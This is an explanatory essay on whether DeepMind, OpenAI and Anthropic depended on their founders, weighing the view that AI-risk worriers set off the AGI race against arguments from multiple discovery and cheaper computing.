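# Whether DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic Depended on Their Founders

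## What it means to ask whether a lab depended on its founders

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best capability of the time. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Some of the people who started or paid for each lab were on record as fearing that advanced AI might escape human control or cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, a New York Times article on the three foundings found that many of the backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it.

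People have drawn different lessons from this. Some think the people who worried about AI started the race they feared, others that somebody would have built such labs anyway, and others that the founders mattered mostly for what kind of labs these became. Each is a claim about what would have happened if things had gone differently, and its meaning needs careful explanation.

### The three labs

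Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Early money came from the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, and from individuals including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and who also advised the company. The online chronology *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel and Tallinn as also being key funders of the first organisations devoted to AI risk. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million, and merged it with Google Brain, its in-house AI group, in April 2023. DeepMind is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI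 Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the change followed model delays and a string of prominent departures.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman and Musk, who together pledged $1 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had taken up AI safety the year before, added $30 million. OpenAI needed more money, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it reorganised again. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors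 may legally weigh a public purpose against profit. The Foundation stayed in control, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), although published figures put its stake at only 22.5 to about 26 per cent. In June, Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

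Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in January 2021. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they did so out of concern that OpenAI under Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely. They raised $124 million that May. Tallinn was one of the earliest investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, and in 2022 people from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research led a much larger round, before FTX collapsed that November. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching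 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company thought this insufficient because the legal form lets directors consider the public without making them answerable to it.

### Four questions inside one

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a particular person or event had been absent and the rest of the world had gone on from there. If a founder never turns up, the investors who would have backed him still have their money and the researchers he would have hired still want jobs. Someone else may raise that money and hire those researchers, perhaps later or less well. That person is the substitute, and the founder's effect is the difference between the lab that existed and what the substitute would have built. Comparing the lab with nothing at all nearly always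 makes the founder look too important.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that without Hassabis a comparable lab would have opened in 2013 instead of 2010, with less interest in AI risk. Then he made no difference to whether such a lab existed, a difference of three years to when, and a real difference to its character. "Did DeepMind depend on Hassabis?" has no single answer in this case. So it helps to split the question:

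1. Existence: would a similar lab have existed?
2. Timing: when would it have appeared?
3. Safety orientation: what would it have said, spent and bound itself to on preventing harm from its models?
4. Wider course: did any of these differences change how AI developed beyond the lab's own walls?

Judging a lab's safety orientation requires looking at its conduct as well as its statements. A founding charter is some evidence, but it is easy to write. A rule that lets outsiders choose most of the board is stronger evidence, because the owners give up control of the board.

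The question about the field's wider course depends on the other three, but their answers don't settle it. A lab could have arrived three years late with little effect on the field if Google Brain or a university group had done the same work meanwhile. A fairly small difference in one lab's habits could also matter a lot if competitors copied it. So one can consistently think that a founder was essential to his company and irrelevant to history.

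### What to remove

"Without the founders" can mean several different things. The smallest change is to remove one person. If Musk had declined to join OpenAI in 2015, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would still have been there, and the question would be whether they could have replaced his share of the money and any help his name gave with recruitment.

A larger removal takes out every founder and backer whose recorded reasons for starting or funding a lab included fear of AI risk. The overlap between the three labs' histories matters here. Musk put money into DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI, Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Anthropic's whole founding team came out of OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would not exist in anything like its known form. It is also unclear whom to remove, because people give mixed reasons for investing and those reasons change. Thiel was a key early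 funder of work on AI risk, yet *Timeline of AI safety* finds no sign of donations from him in that area after 2015. His stake in DeepMind could reasonably be counted as a response to AI risk or as an ordinary bet on a promising start-up, and the size of the removal depends on which.

The largest removal takes out the whole body of concern about AI, including the books, institutes and arguments that persuaded these people. It would have to include the organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of 2014. But it is hard to know where to stop. *Timeline of AI safety* goes back to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might supplant people. It also lists the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, I. J. Good's 1965 account of a machine so intelligent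 that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, and the legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the danger at length in a 2004 book. Posner apparently did not draw on Yudkowsky or Bostrom, according to a blog post by Yudkowsky's institute, which had little reason to play down Yudkowsky's influence.

So the worry would probably have existed without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But the labs might have lacked something they needed, because scattered essays by a mathematician and a judge are not a community in which a worried programmer can meet a neuroscientist looking for money.

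### What counts as a similar lab

The answer also depends on how specifically one describes the lab to be replaced. Many possible companies fit the description "a well-funded company seeking AGI", but only OpenAI fits "OpenAI". Descriptions such as "a company seeking AGI whose founders feared AI" or "a company seeking AGI that a nonprofit controls and that caps its investors' profits" fall in between. Each added condition rules out some substitutes, which makes the founders look more necessary.

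This is often why people talk past one another. Someone who says that OpenAI could not have happened without Altman and Musk and someone who says that a lab like it was coming anyway may agree about every fact but have different labs in mind. It makes sense to choose the description of the lab before looking at the evidence, and to base it on the purpose of the question. If the worry is that the founders sped AI up, the loose description is the relevant one, because any rich and ambitious lab would have pushed the technology forward. If the claim is that they made AI safer, the description has to mention safety, because otherwise we would be assuming that the substitute lab was equally safe.

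A substitute also has to be independent of the lab it stands in for. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company devoted to building a safe AI more capable than people. This doesn't show that safety-minded labs would have appeared without OpenAI, because Sutskever had spent years there. Without it, he might not have become someone who would start such a company, or at least might not have had the reputation that let him raise money for it.

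### When removing one person gives the wrong answer

The obvious test is to take one person away and see whether the lab survives. It can go wrong in two opposite ways.

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are present and each is sufficient without the rest. If two neighbours see smoke coming from the same kitchen and both call the fire brigade, either call would have been enough. By the one-at-a-time test neither call mattered, yet with no calls the house would have burned down. DeepMind's sale looks overdetermined. Google, Facebook and Musk all courted the company, so if Google had dropped out, DeepMind would quite likely still have found a rich owner, though a different one.

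Joint necessity is the reverse. A bank's safe-deposit box opens with two keys, the customer's and the bank's, so each key-holder can truthfully say that it would not have opened without them. If each takes full credit, they claim two openings when there was only one. OpenAI may have been like this. It needed money on a scale that impressed people and researchers whom other researchers wanted to work with. If nobody else could have supplied either, its donors and its scientists were each indispensable. Some formulas divide credit in such cases so that the shares add up to one, but they do not change who was needed.

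When an outcome is overdetermined, the answer depends on how many founders we imagine removing. The founders as a group can have made an enormous difference even if no single founder made much, as with the two callers. Finding a stand-in for each founder therefore doesn't show that none of them mattered if the stand-ins are the other founders.

Real cases are usually less tidy than the fire and the box, because the second cause is often slower. If the other neighbour would have called ten minutes later, the first call still mattered, because in ten minutes a kitchen fire can spread to the whole house. I suspect most of the disagreement about the labs should likewise be about when they would have existed without their founders, rather than whether they would have existed at all.

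### Changing as little as possible

It is easy to write a history in which removing a founder makes all the difference, or none. Such a history is usually considered credible if it changes as little as possible, as late as possible, and has everyone else follow the incentives they are known to have had. Historians sometimes call this a minimal rewrite.

Each part of the rule guards against a different kind of cheating. Changing little matters because every extra change is another possible explanation of the result. Suppose nobody worries about AI, none of the three labs exists, and the most advanced chip-making machinery also spreads to more manufacturers. If AI then arrives late and all at once, we cannot tell whether the missing founders or the chips caused it. Changing late keeps more of the shared history. To ask about Musk and OpenAI, it is better to have him say no in the autumn of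 2015 than to have him never born, which would also remove his investment in DeepMind, his other companies and everyone they employed. Following known incentives stops the writer from making the remaining characters conveniently brilliant or stupid. Google had its own AI group and the money to buy another, and Facebook wanted DeepMind enough to pursue it, so a writer who has both firms lose interest in AI once Hassabis is gone needs to explain why.

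The rule works best on small questions, such as one person's decision in one year, but people most want answers to larger ones. Removing the whole body of concern about AI means rewriting decades of history, so by the rule's standard any account of what follows deserves much less confidence. It is still reasonable to ask the question, but a precise answer, such as a delay of a specific number of months, should be treated as a guess.

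### What kinds of evidence exist

Emails from the time of the foundings are probably the best evidence of motive, because the people writing them did not yet know how things would turn out. Many of OpenAI's became public as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit over its move towards a for-profit structure. They are still biased, since founders write to recruit staff and win over donors, and litigants choose which messages to put before a court. The case also did not settle who had promised what. Eadicicco and Duffy reported that it failed because Musk sued after the legal deadline, and that his lawyer has said he plans to appeal.

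Biographies and interviews fill in what nobody wrote down, but they come after the fact and often rely on people with a stake in the story. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, have a financial stake in the company, which Reuters calculated was worth nearly $150 billion in total at the listing price (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A founder may sincerely remember having been indispensable, but he would be likely to remember it that way even if he had not been.

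Rival bids are harder to fake, since they show what other people were willing to do with their own money. The competition for DeepMind is good evidence that large firms wanted such a lab before 2014, but weaker evidence that any of them would have built one from nothing, because buying a working team is a much easier decision than assembling one.

Departures seem to come closest to showing how a lab would do without a founder, but they only show this for an established lab. OpenAI already had staff, money and a reputation when Dario Amodei left and when its board briefly ousted Altman in 2023, as did DeepMind by the time Hassabis gave up its daily running, which he has now done. A lab that can carry on without a founder may still have needed him to begin. DeepMind's performance under Kavukcuoglu will therefore be almost no evidence of whether it needed Hassabis in 2010, though it will show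 something about how much it depends on him in 2026.

The remaining method is to compare labs whose founders feared AI with labs whose founders did not. None of these methods is an experiment, since nobody assigned founders to companies at random or can rerun the 2010s without one of them. People also move between the labs. AFP reported that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic, and DeepMind co-founder Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft. If Microsoft's safety practices come to resemble DeepMind's, the reason might be that any large AI company ends up with such practices, or that Suleyman brought them with him.

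## The view that risk-minded founders set off the race

Some of the harshest critics of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic share the founders' fears about AI. They think worry about AI risk drew talent and money into AGI years before either would otherwise have gone there, so the people trying to prevent a disaster brought it closer. On this account, warnings about AI led people to found and fund labs when hardly anyone else cared about AGI, each new lab then grew out of distrust of an older one, and the labs competed.

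### Warnings that turned into money

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and danger of machines smarter than people. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile P. Torres writes that Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion after the conference and asked him to fund DeepMind, and that Thiel put in $1.85 million. Tallinn invested the next year, after Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him that AGI might wipe out humanity. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders.

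Musk's investment followed a warning even more directly. He told Hassabis, who was visiting his rocket factory, that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, according to *The control key* (2023), and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

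The argument also depends on other people having been uninterested in AGI, since otherwise somebody else would have supplied the money. Altman has said it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project (Fortune, 2025). He has an obvious reason to remember it that way, since it makes him look brave, but Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, remembers something similar. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently set up one team for AGI safety and another for building AGI, and both had trouble recruiting. Few research scientists wanted to work on AGI, so the team building it consisted mostly of engineers. If AGI was a minority interest even at a company that existed to build it, most outsiders probably ignored it.

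A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who was part of AI-risk circles when OpenAI began, says it was "kind of crazy" in 2015 to expect any profit from AI. That claim is hard to accept, because DeepMind had sold for at least $400 million the year before. A fairer claim is that OpenAI was a nonprofit, so its first donors must have had some motive other than profit.

Governments seem to have been harder to persuade than investors. In 2017 Musk warned a meeting of US state governors about AI and asked them to regulate it while they still could. Gregory writes in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter that accompanies a podcast on the subject, that people ignored the warning. Less than a week before the speech, Sutskever had emailed Musk, who was then funding OpenAI, about how the lab could secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

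### Distrust and competition

A few weeks after his conversation with Hassabis, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and Google later bought the company. Page, a friend of Musk's, was a guest at his birthday party in July 2015. Rivlin (2025) writes in *AI Valley* that the two argued bitterly about AI that summer and that the race was always personal for Musk. In December Musk co-founded OpenAI. In 2021 the Amodeis and their colleagues, who had lost confidence in Altman's OpenAI, started Anthropic. In early 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced another lab, xAI.

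Anyone who thinks the existing labs are in the wrong hands has a reason to start another, which gives those labs a new competitor. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the New York Times article on the foundings, gives this account. According to its summary, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, people who feared AI decided to build it themselves, and distrust then "fueled a spiraling competition".

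Safety researchers also carried the competition from one lab to another. DeepMind's senior scientists paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models, partly because they thought an AI needed some kind of body or virtual world to learn in. Then Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined DeepMind and told his colleagues that they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on DeepMind's first large language model. Ngo bases this account partly on memory and partly on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*.

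Ordinary commercial rivalry explains some of this too. Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind before Musk and Page fell out, and both would have wanted a team of talented researchers even without a fear of extinction. There is good evidence that distrust led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is much harder to tell whether the companies would have competed less without that distrust.

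### The people who hold this view

The most quoted passage comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. Yudkowsky created LessWrong around 2009, and the web forum became a centre for discussion of AI risk. In early 2023 Lightcone decided to close an office it ran in Berkeley for people working on such risks. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the internal messages explaining why. Habryka's message blamed, among others, the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He thought their ideas had "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three labs, with a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that advanced AI would come noticeably sooner. He would have preferred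 a world with none of the three, though he said he was quite uncertain.

In an older message, which he reposted with it, Habryka argued that learning about AI risk had made people speed up rather than hesitate. He pointed out that people with such worries were responsible for a large share of progress towards AGI. He acknowledged that the community might simply attract clever people who are open to strange ideas and would have done well in AI anyway. He thought this somewhat less likely but didn't say why. If he is wrong, most of these people would have gone into AI without ever hearing of Yudkowsky, and their achievements are little evidence of what the warnings caused. Habryka also suspected that some of his gloom came from feeling alienated as his social circle became more professional. He deserves credit for saying so, but it is also a reason to treat his estimate as an impression.

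The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* on Marginal Revolution, crediting it to both men although the message was Habryka's. Cowen accepted the claim about influence but gave it "a different valence". He congratulated the movements on how much they had achieved and argued that nobody can separate interest in funding AI safety from AI progress, because without progress few people would care about safety. He also described the "Doomsters" as "de facto the greatest accelerationists", but because of their effect on governments, not on the labs. He thought talk of extinction would hand AI to national security officials, who he implied would be much less inclined than Brussels to restrain it. Cowen's agreement is useful because he had no guilt about the labs that might have led him to exaggerate the movements' influence, but he offered no new evidence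 about the foundings.

Ngo's account is more detailed and harsher. He uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goals, and he thinks alignment researchers at all three labs did this by advancing language models in the name of safety. He blames a habit of justifying work by its likely effects. The future could go so many ways, he argues, that someone who wants to work on an exciting project can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps. He also says that people, himself included, were afraid to criticise powerful colleagues. He joined OpenAI largely for the prestige and closeness to power, and he once downvoted a post criticising the community's silence about AI companies.

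Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to achieve the reverse of what they intend. He also rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim, in *Empire of AI*, that the race to build enormous language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks she underrates how steadily computing power gets cheaper. If he is right, someone else would have started the race, and the remaining dispute is over how long that would have taken. The answer depends partly on RLHF and on whether fast progress used up an overhang.

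Torres goes further and writes that without the doomers "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". The essay's evidence is a series of connections, such as who spoke at which conference and who invested in which company. These connections show that people who feared AI were present at every founding, but not that the companies needed them. Thiel's money, for example, mattered less if another investor would have said yes a few months later. The evidence much better supports Torres's more careful claim that without the Singularity Summit, DeepMind might not have got going, or at least not when it did. Torres also calls the rationalist and EA movements the greatest danger in the whole affair, so it is unsurprising that the essay plays up their influence.

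### What Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is worth

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

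Altman did write the post, but he was teasing. According to the newsletter, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers two months earlier for the coming end of humanity, and the post was Altman's retort. Torres also thinks he was partly trolling. So the claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is very weak evidence. But an insult like this needs some truth to sting, and parts of the post can be checked. Altman wasn't a party to DeepMind's fundraising, but Hagey and Torres both report that Yudkowsky helped connect the company with Thiel.

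Altman's word counts for more on OpenAI because he was one of the people who decided to start it. But he had a motive to credit Yudkowsky, a fierce critic of OpenAI, because doing so makes the criticism look silly and Altman look less responsible. "Critical" is also vague. Altman could have meant that Yudkowsky's arguments persuaded the founders, or that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind and DeepMind then alarmed them. Either way, the post suggests that the founders had Yudkowsky's ideas in mind, but it can't show that they wouldn't have started OpenAI without him.

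### "Someone will build it anyway"

The usual explanation for why people build a technology they fear is that they expect someone to build it anyway and want that person to be careful. Altman made this argument to Musk in May 2015, in the email proposing the lab that became OpenAI. Torres attributes the same reasoning to the doomers in general and adds that they think they are cleverer than ordinary people. Some may be vain, but a modest person could reach the same conclusion by thinking the other likely builders were careless.

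The belief that someone will build AGI anyway can come true because enough people believe it and act on it. Suppose three groups could each build AGI. Each would prefer that nobody did, but if somebody is going to, each would rather do it itself. If all three stay out, none has a reason to start, but if all three are building, none has a reason to stop, because the other two would carry on. Which situation they end up in depends on what they expect of each other.

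If the example also includes a company that wants the profits and has no fear of AI, that company will build regardless of what the others do. The three worried groups will then build as well, and their prediction would have been correct even if they had never acted on it. The outcome depends on whether the fearless company exists and when it arrives. If it arrived ten years later, the worried groups could all have waited those ten years.

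Ngo thinks the real case was closer to the first version. He expects that the people who released ChatGPT in November 2022 told themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't, though he doesn't remember their reasoning well. He says the main candidates were other researchers who also claimed to be motivated by alignment and were making the same excuse, which he calls a "colossal coordination failure".

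An email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 gives him some support. It came out in Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes it on his blog. Altman argued that releasing a model would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Someone who thought competitors were coming regardless would have little reason to try to discourage them. If anything, ChatGPT had the opposite effect, since it drew billions of dollars into the field.

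In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj compares the AI founders with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard first tried to keep the idea quiet and only later, fearing a German bomb, urged the United States to build one. henryaj thinks the AI community should have tried secrecy for longer, because it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions on training language models. The comparison supports this view more than henryaj says, because the German project turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. But it also shows how hard it is to judge a rival from outside, and henryaj admits that nobody knows whether AI would have gone the same way anyway.

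This explains why people who feared AI raced one another, but it doesn't show that everyone else would have stayed out. Google and Facebook already had money and an interest in AI. Even if few companies were training large language models before OpenAI did, the others may just have been slower to start. Because OpenAI went first, we can't know when they would have started without it.

People did hold back in a few small cases. Ngo writes that Janus, an independent researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) more than a year before it became common and, as Ngo understands it, did not publicise the idea for fear of speeding up AI. In a reply to Ngo's post, a member of the research group ACS says that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose to work on theory instead. The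 group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. These cases suggest that someone else will find an easy idea fairly soon, and that people who hold back are worse off for it. They are much weaker evidence about whether someone else would have founded and funded DeepMind in 2010, when the field was small and money was scarce.

### Hindsight, and what would refute the view

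In hindsight, it is easy to trace a race back to whoever was there at the start. The best reply from people who hold this view is that some people objected early. Habryka wrote his message about warnings speeding people up in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT. Ngo lists older criticism, including the blogger Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI, but says there was very little such discussion before ChatGPT. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls that the most careful thinkers in AI-risk circles opposed founding OpenAI at all.

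This is a decent answer to the charge that nobody could have known. It is weaker in Habryka's case, because all three labs already existed by October 2022, so he was ahead of the boom but not the foundings. It also doesn't solve another problem with hindsight, which is that we can see only what actually happened. Even if someone predicted in 2015 that OpenAI would cause a race, and a race followed, that doesn't show that Google wouldn't have started the same race in 2018.

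It would count heavily against the view if documents from before 2014 showed Google or Facebook planning and budgeting for AGI on the advice of people with no connection to Yudkowsky or his readers. That would be the fearless company in the example. It would also hurt the view if DeepMind's early backers could have been replaced by investors who cared only about returns and were ready to fund it. If unconnected companies spent more on language models as computing got cheaper, with no jump after OpenAI's releases, then hardware probably determined the pace of development. A jump after ChatGPT would show that its release mattered, but a popular chatbot from a company with no interest in AI risk might have had the same effect. Proof that someone would have built such labs by 2040 would refute Torres's strongest claim, but not the claim that fear made AI arrive sooner.

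People who hold this view also have to decide in advance who counts as a believer. LessWrong's ideas have spread so widely through the AI industry that almost any lab will have a founder who has read about them or an employee who worries about extinction. If one such person is enough to credit a lab to the believers, almost no lab could count as independent, and the view would be nearly impossible to disprove.

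## The view that similar labs would have appeared anyway

People who think the labs' founders were replaceable often cite the history of invention. Scientists and inventors working independently have often made the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that the discovery would have been made without any one of them. Hassabis, Altman and the Amodeis may likewise have been the first to do what other people were about to do.

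### One invention, several inventors

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected cases of people independently making the same invention, using scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. The cases dated from 1420 to 1901, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), and covered 148 inventions, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, rhetorically, whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

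The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and discoveries that only one person made singletons. In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), which would make singletons the cases that need explaining. One of his better arguments, which the historian John Hedley Brooke describes, is that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which would be odd if nobody else were close. A singleton may therefore be a discovery that others would have made if someone had not published it first.

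Merton still thought that geniuses mattered, because each does the work of many less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. If that also holds for founders, it might take several people to replace Hassabis, and they might need years to find one another.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes virtually certain once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of people are paying attention to the problem. He admitted that nobody had worked out how many people that takes, because historians know who succeeded but usually not how many tried and failed. He warned that if only a few people are working on a problem, its solution may be far from inevitable, at least for some time.

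### What the lists leave out

A list of inventions that several people made independently leaves out those that only one person made, so we can't use it to estimate how common such multiples are. The entries are also broad. "The steamboat", for example, counts as a single invention, although James Rumsey's boat was driven by a jet of water and Robert Fulton's by paddle wheels. Nearly everything has several inventors if it is described loosely enough, just as a loosely described lab has many possible founders.

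Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count discoveries made only once as well as those made more than once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to a result on their current project. Clancy assumes that they were on average halfway through, which makes the risk about 2.5 per cent for a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, a later study found that independent teams had worked out the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. Clancy calculates that if a researcher drops an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have published it 20 years later.

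These figures are for ordinary papers, and important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea had a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance of nobody finding it in 20 years would be only 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that when people can see an idea will be big, enough of them work on it that it doesn't depend on any one person. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only later are more likely to be missed, because few people are working on them.

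In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) are more confident that Merton was right. They took 12,564 influential papers that later researchers tended to cite in place of the older work behind them, and looked for groups that had displaced the same older work. They found many such groups and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable in the right intellectual conditions. But papers can displace the same work without being independent. For example, Li and her colleagues say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data. Li and her colleagues also say that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen. Founders and funders supply these, so they can still have a large influence even if a strong version of the theory is true.

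### Were the conditions in place for AI?

Merton's condition about tools was probably met soon after DeepMind opened. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest. For about 15 per cent of the images, none of its five guesses was the right label, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, but he did this work at a university and didn't need a risk-minded backer.

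Graphics chips support the view that the founders were replaceable, because gamers paid for the chips' development and chip makers would have kept improving them even if nobody had worried about AI. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to try an idea. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. Ten years later the same experiment would cost about $3 million, which a university department or a start-up could afford. A missing founder would then matter less each year, because more and more people could take their place.

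Google and Facebook were also hiring leading researchers soon after the 2012 result. People would have known the idea of a thinking machine without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The Turing test was famous, philosophy students discussed whether machines could think, and Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 was front-page news. Science fiction was full of robots, and writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were publishing predictions of when computers would match the brain.

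It is less clear that enough people were paying attention to AGI itself. People could know about AGI without working on it, and Altman and Ngo both remember it as a minority interest well after 2012. A company could hire image-recognition experts to sort photographs and sell advertisements without planning to build AGI. In Clancy's terms, AGI in 2010 looks like an idea whose importance was hard to see in advance. Its importance was easier to see by 2015, after Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, and by 2021, after OpenAI had shown what large language models could do. So the theory of multiple discovery fits OpenAI better than DeepMind, and Anthropic better still, if we take the earlier labs as given.

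### Worlds without Yudkowsky and Bostrom

A commenter on LessWrong guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, AI in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind where it actually was. The commenter thinks different people and companies would have led, with less attention to catastrophe and less work on alignment. The commenter accepts that Yudkowsky helped founders and funders to meet, but compares him to a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction that would have happened anyway. Many people were looking for similar opportunities, so the commenter thinks some other combination of them would have done something similar, perhaps a bit later or less well.

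The figure is a guess, not based on a calculation. It applies to the field as a whole, so even if it is right, any one lab could have been delayed much longer.

Another participant in the discussion replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. They asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field with the goals they had at the time. They added that technologies within reach can still stall without excitement and commercial pressure, as solar and nuclear power did for long periods. The solar comparison is weaker than it looks, because solar panels needed buyers who wanted solar power before they could become cheap, whereas graphics chips became cheap thanks to people who had no interest in AI. But cheap chips don't determine what people train on them, and the question about language models is a good one,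 since the companies with the most money were not obviously the most likely to try building them.

Another commenter wrote in 2026 that it was roughly true to say the AI safety community had created OpenAI. Musk cared about AI largely because of Bostrom and people like him, and Altman and Brockman had told him that Hassabis couldn't be trusted with AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark, a leading figure in AI safety, welcomed the new lab in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. But the commenter thought the community's help had been unnecessary, because AI was always going to be important and in a market economy several firms would probably have competed to build it. Musk or some other billionaire might have needed a different pitch, but most founders believe they are doing good, and a rival to DeepMind could have said it was preventing a monopoly.

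A founding email full of warnings is therefore poor evidence that the warnings were necessary. Altman wanted Musk's money, so he had good reason to talk about what worried Musk. With another donor, he could have talked about medicine or competition with Google. But the argument assumes that DeepMind already exists and that someone wants to compete with it, so it can't explain where DeepMind came from. A different pitch would also probably have produced a different lab, since a donor who wanted returns would have been unlikely to fund a nonprofit.

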